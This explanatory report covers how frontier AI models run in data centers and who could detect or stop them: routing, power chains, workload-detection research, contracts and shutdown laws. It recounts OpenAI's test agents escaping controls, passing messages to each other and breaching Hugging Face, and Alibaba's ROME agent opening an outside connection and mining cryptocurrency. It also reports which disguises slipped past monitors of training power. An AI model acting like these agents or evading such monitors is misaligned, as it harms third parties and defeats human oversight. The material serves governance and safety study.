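# Data center operations staff and the shutdown of frontier AI

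## How a frontier model runs in a data center, and who works there

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies train and run these models on large clusters of specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) and similar designs. They keep the chips in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections to thousands of servers. Some of the people who keep a model running work on site. Others work remotely, and the people who balance the electricity supply work for a utility.

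These workers could almost always shut off a dangerous model if it ran in a single building. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organization RAND, on how a local cutoff would work: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thought it almost impossible to do the same on a global scale. A global shutdown is harder because companies spread one model over many machines, sites and employers.

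### The path of a request

When a user sends a question to a hosted model, the text goes over the internet to the developer's software, which checks the account and then finds machines to do the work. According to *RouteBalance* (2026), a paper on this kind of software, one program usually picks a model from a fleet of larger and smaller ones, and then a load balancer picks one of that model's running copies, called replicas.

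A scheduler runs beneath both programs and has already assigned the replicas to servers. On rented machines, the cloud provider does part of this job, using its own scheduler to assign servers to customers. Lockwood's notes on what the developer Anthropic has disclosed about running its Claude models list Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler. Kubernetes can restart a job on another server when the first one fails, which helps during an outage but makes it harder to stop the job by switching servers off.

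A replica is too big for one chip. *Load Balancing with Evolving Workloads in Large-Scale Language Model Serving* (2026) reports that one large model has about 1.34 terabytes of parameters, while an Nvidia H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the model therefore takes ten of these chips, not counting the memory needed for conversations. *Simple is Better* (2026) defines an instance as the smallest unit that a provider deploys, a group of chips that can answer requests by itself. The instance works in two phases. In "prefill" it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token, a word or piece of a word. In "decode" it adds one token at a time until the answer is complete.

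The answer goes back to the user. The model runs in many places, so the next user's question may go to other chips in another state. A single conversation moves around less. According to Lockwood, Anthropic pins each session to particular servers so that they can reuse earlier computation.

Two faults at Anthropic show that engineers control this layer. In August 2025 a routing error affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour (InfoQ, 2025). In January 2026 mismatched settings on some servers caused the load balancer to overload part of the fleet, and users saw about two hours of errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) attributes the repair to a corrected configuration, a change that an engineer makes from a desk. The same engineers could route all traffic away from a model without going near a server.

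### Training, inference and the stored weights

Training produces a model's weights, the stored numbers that make it up. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. A training run uses a huge cluster of chips for one job, and the chips constantly exchange results, so developers have preferred to keep each run in one place. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI expected single-site training to stay the norm for two more years, partly because links between sites add points of failure, but it was far from certain.

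Inference needs much less hardware than training and splits up easily, since one user's request rarely depends on another's. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that this makes it harder to shut down a finished model by cutting the power, because the model can run in many buildings that are too small to have trained it and are harder to spot. Training and inference also often share machines. Anthropic (2026) reported that it trains and serves Claude on more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a technician who cut power to some of those racks might interrupt a training run, a hospital's chatbot or both.

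Companies serve a frontier model from many sites mainly for capacity and reliability. No single building has enough chips and power for every customer, and a service that runs in several places can keep running if one fails. Speed matters less, because Epoch AI calculated that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Under its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic also planned more inference in Asia and Europe for customers there. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave "greater resilience" as one benefit of running Claude on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

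Each site that serves the model needs its own copy of the weights, stored as files on drives. The servers load these files into chip memory when a replica starts. Cutting the power clears the chip memory but leaves the files on the drives. Storing the weights also takes far less hardware than running them, which matters for any shutdown. 1.34 terabytes of weights would fit on one ordinary hard drive, but running them takes at least ten expensive chips.

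A developer does not always have access to every copy of its model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Security* documentation says that all of these models run on infrastructure that AWS owns and manages. Another AWS page, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, says that each provider's models are kept in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. AWS adopted this rule to protect customers' data, but it also means that a developer would have to go through AWS to stop those copies. Customers cannot access the weights either. When Slack ran a model in a sealed private network across several AWS regions, its engineers managed the deployment but had no access to the weights.

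### The path of the electricity

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists the main electrical equipment in a data center, and gentic.news gives the order in which power passes through it. A high-voltage line from the grid ends at a substation, which lowers the voltage. Switchgear, a bank of large breakers, divides the supply among parts of the site, and further transformers lower the voltage again. The current then runs through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics can supply power for minutes if the grid fails. Distribution units split the current into smaller circuits. The last stretch is often a busway, an enclosed run of metal bars above the rows of racks. Generators feed into this chain when the grid fails.

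The wires end at the rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's example, an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI. Fans can't remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, and large outdoor chillers get rid of it. The rack therefore depends on the cooling plant as well as the power supply. The whole facility draws about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and a one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as around a million American homes.

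Engineers design all of this so that no single failure stops the servers. Epoch AI notes that plans for one of the Amazon sites Anthropic uses include 238 diesel emergency generators. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Some racks also have batteries, according to IFP's description of a modern data hall. Anyone trying to cut power to the chips would have to switch off each of these sources too, and at a site like Abilene the grid may not be the first source of power.

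### The people at each layer

Facility technicians work in two trades. Microsoft calls those who look after power, cooling and emergency response "critical environment technicians". It says its datacenter technicians install, configure and repair the servers. Its careers page lists jobs in both trades, including one night shift, as "fully on-site".

Keith Fong, a mechanical engineer at a colocation site in Singapore, belongs to the first trade. In The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026), Fong describes walking six floors to check for hot spots and burning smells, answering alarms, and planning for air-conditioning failures. When grid power fails, the lights may flicker, but the servers keep running. Fong's team scheduled no maintenance on November 11 because customers expected heavy traffic from an online shopping sale. "There must be no downtime at all," Fong says. Guards,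 a fence with sensors, and double-door "mantraps" control who gets into the data halls.

The developer's on-call engineer may work under the opposite instruction. OpenAI changed its procedures after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is the company's own assessment in hindsight. The rule is unusual in this line of work because the default is to pause the activity rather than leave it running.

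Cloud operators are the link between the developer and the data center. They manage servers, networks and customer accounts, mostly from off site, using tools such as management controllers, small computers that can power a server on or off remotely. The grid dispatcher, who also works off site, balances electricity supply and demand for a whole region and can order cuts in electricity use.

| Person | Usual employer | Where | What the job controls |
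|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's on-call engineer | AI developer | Remote | The model's software, traffic and user accounts |
| Cloud operator | Cloud provider | Mostly remote | Servers, networks, customer accounts |
| Facility technician (power and cooling) | Site owner, landlord or contractor | On site | Breakers, UPS, generators, chillers |
| Facility technician (hardware) | Cloud provider, developer or contractor | On site | Individual servers and cables |
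| Guard | Site owner or security contractor | On site | Entry to the site and its halls |
| Colocation landlord's manager | Landlord | On site or at an office | Space, power and cooling for tenants |
| Grid dispatcher | Utility or grid organization | Control room elsewhere | Supply to a site or district |

### Owned sites, rented clouds and colocation halls

Reporting lines depend on the kind of site. The simplest case is a developer that runs its own data center, as xAI does with Colossus, where it trains its Grok models. An Atlantic article reproduced in the AI Incident Database compares the site's yearly electricity use at full power to that of 200,000 American households. At a site like this, the engineer who understands the model and the technician at the breaker can share an employer, or at least a manager who can contact both.

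In a rented cloud region, the developer and the cloud provider divide the work. The provider employs or hires the technicians, owns the servers and runs the scheduler, and the developer is a very large customer. A technician there sees racks assigned to an account. The developer's engineers can stop their own software on the rented machines, but they have no reason to know which breaker powers the machines.

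Fong's employer is a colocation company, which rents out space, power and cooling to customers who own the computers. Its staff touch those computers only on request, through a service called "remote hands", in which they check or troubleshoot equipment for a customer who cannot come in person. If the customer is a cloud provider that rents its servers to an AI developer, one company supplies the power, another owns the servers and a third runs the model.

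One model can run under several of these arrangements at once. According to Converge Digest, Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips across large clouds, smaller specialist providers and dedicated AI facilities. Anthropic also offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No single facility manager could switch off more than part of this capacity.

### Intervention owners

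*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), published in November by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the means of stopping an AI system into "intervention levels", which run from the hardware and buildings up to the software and networks through which the system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of a switch and can carry out an order to use it. The owner need not be the developer. Ownership is also separate from shutdown authority, the recognized right to order or carry out a stop. For example, a technician who can trip a breaker may have no authority to do so.

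An owner can act narrowly or broadly at every level. On the network, an owner can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. In the building, an owner can disconnect one chip or the entire data center. Software allows finer control. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Broad actions do more collateral damage, as Feldgoise and colleagues stress. In a shared hall, that damage harms tenants who have nothing to do with the model.

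Colgan and colleagues arrange similar measures as a ladder of six rungs and name who would act on each:

1. The developer or the deployer, a firm that runs the model in its own product, detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider cuts network access and revokes credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center operator shuts down the facility.
5. Network carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators disconnect the site under compulsion.
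6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity.

Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise measure and costs the most. The ladder is only a plan, and people might skip steps in a real emergency. Under this plan, though, facility staff act fairly late, after the people best able to observe the model have failed or refused to stop it.

According to the CSET analysis, before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure to end it is, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Locating the incident is most of the difficulty, because a load balancer spreads requests across many servers.

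### Four meanings of "stop"

An order to stop a model can mean four different things, and they call for different people.

A *throttled* model keeps running, but with fewer requests a minute, fewer users or fewer chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that was still in committee in mid-September, lists throttling separately from suspending a model and shutting it down. Developers and cloud operators can throttle a model, but a facility technician has no practical way to do so except by removing machines.

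A model is *paused* when it stops answering but everything needed to resume stays in place. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality at that scale, so it shut the models down for everyone, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. The commentator adakonig writes in *The Wrong Lever* that the order ended on June 30, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also describes the block as temporary. The order concerned access, so it did not require anyone to cut power, and the chips could have kept serving other models throughout.

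When chips are *powered down*, they lose electricity and whatever was running on them stops. The weights remain on the drives, and replicas at other sites keep running. This is the outcome facility technicians and grid dispatchers can bring about, and the one most people seem to picture when they talk about pulling the plug.

A model is *deleted* when someone erases its weights. For the model to be gone, they have to erase every copy, including backups, copies in cloud providers' accounts and stolen copies. The House bill would instead require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights and the records of what the model did. A company could fully obey such an order and still be able to restart the model the next day.

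Whether a given worker could stop the model depends on what the worker knows about what is running on the machines, what the worker may do without someone else's order, and what the worker can switch off, physically or remotely. Colgan and colleagues sketch a case in which a worker could have one of these without the others. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, hospital systems and utilities among them, and sends the firm falsified logs. The model's original developer has no operational control over the agent or its servers. A technician in the hall could cut power to the rack in a minute or so, but would have no reason to suspect that rack and no instruction to touch it.

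## What operations staff can know about a running model

Somebody has to notice a dangerous model before anyone can stop it. That takes situational awareness, which for data center staff means knowing whether something is running in their facility, what it is and whether it is behaving dangerously.

Operations staff can nearly always tell that something is running, and with the right instruments they can often work out what kind of job it is. They can hardly ever tell whether a model is misbehaving, because the evidence is in what it writes and which computers it contacts, and a power meter doesn't measure either of those.

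### What each job lets a person see

Power and temperature readings show whether a hall is busy or idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how AI loads affect power networks, reports that a site in the middle of a training run can fall from nearly full power to an idle level of 20% to 25% within seconds, and recover just as fast. A technician at the switchgear would see the drop, and so would a grid dispatcher if the site is big enough. Temperatures rise and fall with power use, because a chip turns practically all of its electricity into heat. But these readings don't identify the workload. A hall at full load could be training the next frontier model, serving a chatbot or rendering a film.

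A hardware technician works from repair tickets, which list the rack, the slot and the failed part. A ticket may also show whose server it is, but it won't show what the customer is using it for.

Cloud operators know which account rents which servers, how much data goes in and out, and whether a security tool has raised an alarm. They can often read the counters built into each chip. They also have billing records, but these give poor warning because they arrive late and a customer who reserves whole servers pays the same whatever runs on them. Job names would help, but on rented machines they are usually kept in the developer's own scheduler, and an engineer can call a job anything.

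| Person | Can see | Cannot normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Facility technician (power and cooling) | Power, temperature and alarms for a circuit, rack or hall | Which job is using the power |
| Facility technician (hardware) | Rack positions, failed parts, repair tickets | Software and stored data |
| Cloud operator | Accounts, server counts, network volume, security alerts, chip counters, bills | Prompts, answers, weights |
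| Developer's on-call engineer | Job names, logs, the model's reasoning and actions | Breakers, and copies in other companies' accounts |
| Grid dispatcher | Total power draw of a site | Anything inside the fence |

### What contracts and encryption hide

Some of these gaps are deliberate. A colocation landlord's staff have no right to look inside a tenant's machines. Cloud providers promise their customers something similar about their own employees. A provider can forbid its staff to read customers' data or, more strongly, build its servers so that staff have no way to read it. Employees sometimes break rules, so a customer with valuable model weights will want the servers built that way.

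Confidential computing is designed to keep a server's administrator from reading the data the server processes. Encryption normally protects data in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and someone who controls the server could then copy it out of memory. With confidential computing, the chip does the work in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, and the administrator doesn't hold the keys. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded, so the customer can check it before sending any data.

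The signed statement could also help an operator. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed using these sealed areas on Nvidia's GPUs to confirm that a model in use is the same one that evaluators tested, without showing either side the other's secrets. An operator with such a statement would know which model was on the machine but not what it was doing. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that the chips available at the time could resist a well-resourced state. The encryption doesn't affect the power supply, so a technician can switch off a sealed server as easily as any other.

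Providers could monitor running models more closely than they do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of overseeing models while they run and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. Privacy makes this difficult. A provider can check for large training runs by looking at a few big customers and a few long jobs, but to find a dangerous agent by reading queries, it would have to read everyone's. Ansari finds the law on this much less developed than the technology. The ratings also assume a fairly cooperative company, and Ansari judged none of the twenty methods adequate against a capable state running its own model.

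### Reading the workload from its electricity

Operators who are not allowed to look at the data can still observe its physical effects. In a training run, thousands of chips work through a batch of data at the same time, then slow down together while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and power drops by roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference has no such cycle, because requests arrive at random and the chips process them as they arrive.

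Three teams have tried to detect this difference, each at a different distance from the chip, mostly for use in treaties that would limit training. Two worked on real machines and one in simulation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chip itself. They recorded nine values that Nvidia's GPUs report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else, including inference, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labeled about 3% of the other runs as training. At that rate, a cloud provider with 10,000 jobs that weren't training would get about 300 false alarms.

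Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier with twenty families of disguise, such as padding a training run with idle time or mixing it with inference. They tested each family on a classifier trained without examples of it. Accuracy averaged 95.2% for disguises built without studying the classifier, but was only 43% to 87% on the hardest workloads. The method suits a cloud provider monitoring a tenant who controls the software on the rented machines but not the hardware. A company that owns its machines could report false readings unless the chips were protected against tampering.

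Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a sensor that the machine's owner doesn't control, a probe clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. It took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Using 930 recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Much of the difference came from the moment when a training run updates the weights, because the chip is then waiting on its memory and its power draw goes quiet.

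Four ways of disguising training as inference slowed the training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on other disguises still detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth hid small updates to a few added weights among long stretches of inference, and the classifier detected it in 48% to 88% of recordings. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to 98% or more. However, these results come from a single GPU, and using the method would require someone to fit and guard a clamp on every monitored GPU.

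A meter on the building's supply would be far easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, worked out what such a meter could detect, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. Then it searches for the path from piece to piece that best follows a single, slowly drifting beat:

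score = (total strength along the path − frequency steps taken) ÷ number of pieces

A frequency's strength is the logarithm of how far it stands above the typical level in its piece of the trace, and each frequency step is a sixteenth of a cycle per second. A training run scores high even when overheated chips or slow links make its beat drift. Inference produces scattered peaks, and the penalty for jumping between them keeps its score down. In one example, an inference trace scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

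In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs that no one had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trains anything, so Kimpson and colleagues also combined the windows into a stricter test for a whole day. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. The minute-by-minute or hourly figures used for billing and planning would not show the beat.

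Varying the work in each cycle by extreme amounts was the only one of eight disguises that worked well against the program. The best version hid 73% of the windows, though the stricter test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a trial, a very small model needed 93% more computing to learn as much when its run was disguised this way.

Harmless loads can cause the opposite mistake, because large batches of inference may run in a regular cycle, and so may the circuits that manage a GPU's power. Batteries between the chips and the meter can hide a cycle completely, and a site may install them only to reduce strain on the grid. Mixed workloads also make the pattern harder to see. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) modeled training and inference in one pool of GPUs and found that total power demand evens out, apart from short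 ramps.

Power use may give a site's power planners a rough clue to whether a model is in training or in use. Earlier research cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that training leaves only about 3% of a cloud data center's power capacity to spare, because the servers peak together, while inference leaves about 21%. Network traffic is another clue. Scher and Thiergart point out that a group of chips needs little outside bandwidth to send and receive text, but far more to take part in a training run spread over several groups. Heavy traffic between buildings therefore suggests training, though copying a large dataset would look much the same to someone who sees only the volume of traffic.

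In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by its power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to cheat. The 2026 results are more encouraging, at least against ordinary evaders, but they don't come from anything like a frontier cluster. The largest real machine in the three studies had eight GPUs, and the building meter was simulated because companies don't share measurements of whole facilities.

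### Why the type of workload says little about danger

Even a perfect classifier would identify only roughly what is running. In the Brown University scenario, a firm's hacking agent breaks into hospitals from a leased rack. A classifier would correctly label that rack "inference", but the label would not reveal the hacking, because the chips multiply the same kinds of matrices whether the model is writing ransomware or a cover letter.

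The label is useful for enforcing a limit on large training runs. Staff can learn much less from it about a finished model, and Ansari argues that models now gain much of their ability after training, from longer reasoning and from software that lets them use tools. Models can also do harm during training as well as inference, when developers let them practice with real tools. Of the two best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, one occurred during training and the other during inference.

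### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, when the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers online. At the hardware level, this was inference that OpenAI had scheduled.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident says its staff saw signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages, and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

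Late on July 4, the agents' heavy traffic took Artifactory offline. The next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they shut it down and rebuilt it. The managers responsible for incident response still didn't understand what the message board meant. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8.

They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that searches security data for signals worth a person's attention. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous agent but could not identify the model or its owner. The investigators used an open-weight model to process the attack logs because the best commercial models refused to, as the logs contained real attack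 commands.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual requests involving account permissions, but nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face. On July 20 OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted the company again. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced the finding on July 21, five days after the disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two members of Congress cited the case when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, although they had drafted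 it before the disclosure, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI then had to find every copy of the model. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29 they found another version still running with little traffic. A cloud operator or landlord would have had little chance of finding that version, given that the developer needed most of a week.

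A technician in the building would have seen almost no sign of the attack, because the test was using power as planned. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack involved about 17,600 actions over several days, most of which failed. That is a tiny amount of activity for a data center. The Artifactory outage might have produced a ticket to check a server, but the technician would probably have found the hardware working. The useful evidence was in network and account logs and in the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI at the time monitored mainly for its internal coding agents and much less for research.

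More data might not have helped on June 27. The responders had the right alarm and had traced it to the right test, but the on-call staff still let the test run. A technician would have had even less reason to overrule them.

### The firewall and the ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first warning about ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba, came from the cloud provider. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the ROME team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

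The team first assumed that a wrong setting or an outside attacker had caused the alarms. But the alarms came back over several training runs, with no obvious pattern. The team then compared the alarm times with its own records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Without being asked, the agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which lets someone at that address get into the server, and had used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency.

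Tracing the traffic to the agent took both the provider's and the developer's records. The provider could see forbidden traffic and the servers it came from, but from outside, a misbehaving agent looks much like a human intruder. The developer could see what the agent had done, but only checked because of the firewall. On rented machines, these records often belong to different companies, so one company has to call the other. The person who answers has to rely on the caller's account, which also makes a forged order possible.

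In this case, the power supply might have revealed the mining. A technician walking past would have noticed nothing, because GPUs that mine cryptocurrency run hot and busy, much like GPUs in training. But Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned from 36 mining runs to tell mining from training. A cloud operator with a similar tool might have spotted servers doing work they weren't meant for, if the agent used enough GPU time for the mining to show. The tool would not have detected the connection to the outside address, which needed hardly any computing.

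## Who may order or carry out a shutdown

A technician can cut power to everything on a breaker, but whether they are allowed to usually depends on the reason. If a rack is smoking or a colleague is getting an electric shock, the technician may normally cut the power first and explain afterward. Few site rules would cover a technician who has only heard that a model in the rack is attacking hospitals, and the customer might call cutting the power sabotage.

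A person may be able to stop a model without having permission to do so. Duty is separate from both, because a law or a contract can put a duty on a company that has no way to stop the model. Willingness also matters, since the on-call staff who let OpenAI's ExploitGym test run on June 27 could have stopped it and chose not to.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) tried to find out whether legal authority or technical means are usually missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, had language models from two laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, fraud, deepfakes and similar harms mostly continued because nobody had clear legal authority to intervene. With robots, vehicles and AI agents, the technical means were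 mostly missing. Data centers don't fit this pattern well, since their technicians have a crude technical means of stopping a model but no authority to use it in response to the model's behavior.

### Who may shut down a chemical plant

The chemical industry has long had rules about who may shut down a plant. In the United States, federal safety rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", who must carry it out safely and in time. Other workers who see the hazard may have only a right to refuse dangerous work, which protects them but does not stop the plant. The Supreme Court recognized that right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) for workers who reasonably believe a task would cause death or serious injury.

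California adopted new rules on shutdowns at oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond. Employers must let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and must let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

The right to refuse would be of little use to data center staff. A technician who won't repair a rack because its model is hacking hospitals is in no personal danger, so the *Whirlpool* rule would probably not protect the technician from being fired. The refinery rule fits better, because a similar rule would let the technician report a suspicion to someone who has the logs to judge whether the model was misbehaving and the authority to stop it. Most AI laws lack such a channel. Perez found that nearly all of them rely on what the regulated company knows and disregard what bystanders see.

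Trains already separate the power to raise an alarm from the power to stop the train. On current carriages, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. This system fails if nobody responds to the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm, but they saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An alarm that anyone can use is also open to misuse. One British train company counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018.

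### Sequenced shutdown

Some processes have to stop in a fixed order, which Perez calls a "sequenced shutdown". A running refinery contains heat, pressure and reacting chemicals, and an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak the operators want to prevent. Trained operators therefore follow written procedures, supported by automatic sensors and valves, until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Even when a federal court halts dangerous work, the law requires the court to allow a "safe and orderly" stop.

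A rail disaster in Quebec shows how a shutdown that is the correct response to a local problem can contribute to a larger one. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes to stay in place. That night a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town center, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

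AI agents need a shutdown sequence, although the physical case for one is weaker in a data center because servers don't explode when they lose power. The program that sends an agent's emails or runs its code is ordinarily on a different company's servers from the model, so it can still carry out instructions it has already received if staff stop the model first. Cutting the power can also corrupt the logs that investigators would need. A sensible order would usually be to revoke the agent's passwords and keys, save the logs, stop the model, and switch off the machines only if the model couldn't be stopped otherwise. A technician can perform only the final step and may be unable to tell whether anyone has done the others.

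### What contracts allow

A company's right to stop providing a service to another company comes mostly from their contract. Standard cloud terms generally let the provider suspend customers who don't pay, or whose use of the service breaks the law or endangers the provider's systems or other people. The provider can often suspend service immediately when there is a security risk, and the terms usually limit what it owes if the suspension was a mistake. Colocation agreements usually let a landlord cut off a tenant if there is a hazard to the building or, after notice, if rent is unpaid. The largest AI developers negotiate their own terms and rarely publish them.

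A security clause of this kind would probably have let Alibaba Cloud suspend the servers on which the ROME agent was probing the internal network. A colocation landlord would have a weaker case, because an agent that attacks a distant hospital poses no hazard to the landlord's building. In both cases the right belongs to the company, and a technician would need a manager's instruction to use it. The clauses permit suspension but do not require it, so a provider that does nothing normally does not breach its contract with the customer.

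Ansari cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues that cloud providers should help regulators by securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. The proposal grew out of concern about large training runs, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how it would operate for inference.

A developer can also revoke a company's license to use its model, and California law requires this in one narrow case. Under the state's AI Transparency Act, a developer has 96 hours to revoke the license of a company that has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The company must then stop using the system. The rule took effect on August 2, 2026. It concerns labels rather than dangerous behavior, and other licensees can keep running the same system.

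Companies that share a deployment have no legal duty to help one another stop it, according to Perez. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to agree in writing on the technical access and assistance that the provider of a high-risk system needs to comply with the law, but not on what happens in an emergency. A joint response therefore depends on goodwill. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a voluntary group to contain it, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

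### Orders that governments can already give

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without a shutdown law. On June 12, 2026, it issued Anthropic an export-control order about foreign users, which it never published. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. The company disputed the evidence but accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It restored access in stages, after training a filter against the weakness that had worried the government.

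Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Three of these are about stopping a system in operation:

- *European Union:* Providers of high-risk systems have to build in a way for a human overseer to interrupt them. A company that uses such a system has to suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority can press the stop button itself.
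- *South Korea:* The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The law doesn't name a lead agency.
- *Vietnam:* Developers and providers have to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the responsible state agencies can order a suspension themselves.

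Apart from general emergency powers over electricity, none of the forty covers the servers that run a model, the chips in them or the power supply, which are the parts that operations staff control. For example, an official could order a Korean provider to stop its model, but the law doesn't mention the landlord of the building where the model runs.

American states have concentrated on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours about a critical incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the officials who receive the report power to interrupt the model.

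The developers' published safety policies don't settle who may order a shutdown either. Perez read the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or halt development or to withhold a model, but no provision for stopping a model that is already running. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the company's highest threshold for cyber abilities. It paused internal work that didn't meet its tighter security rules, moved the model into isolated test environments, and continued development.

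### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security a direct power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the department would have 90 days after enactment to require covered companies to be able to:

- stop a model's inference
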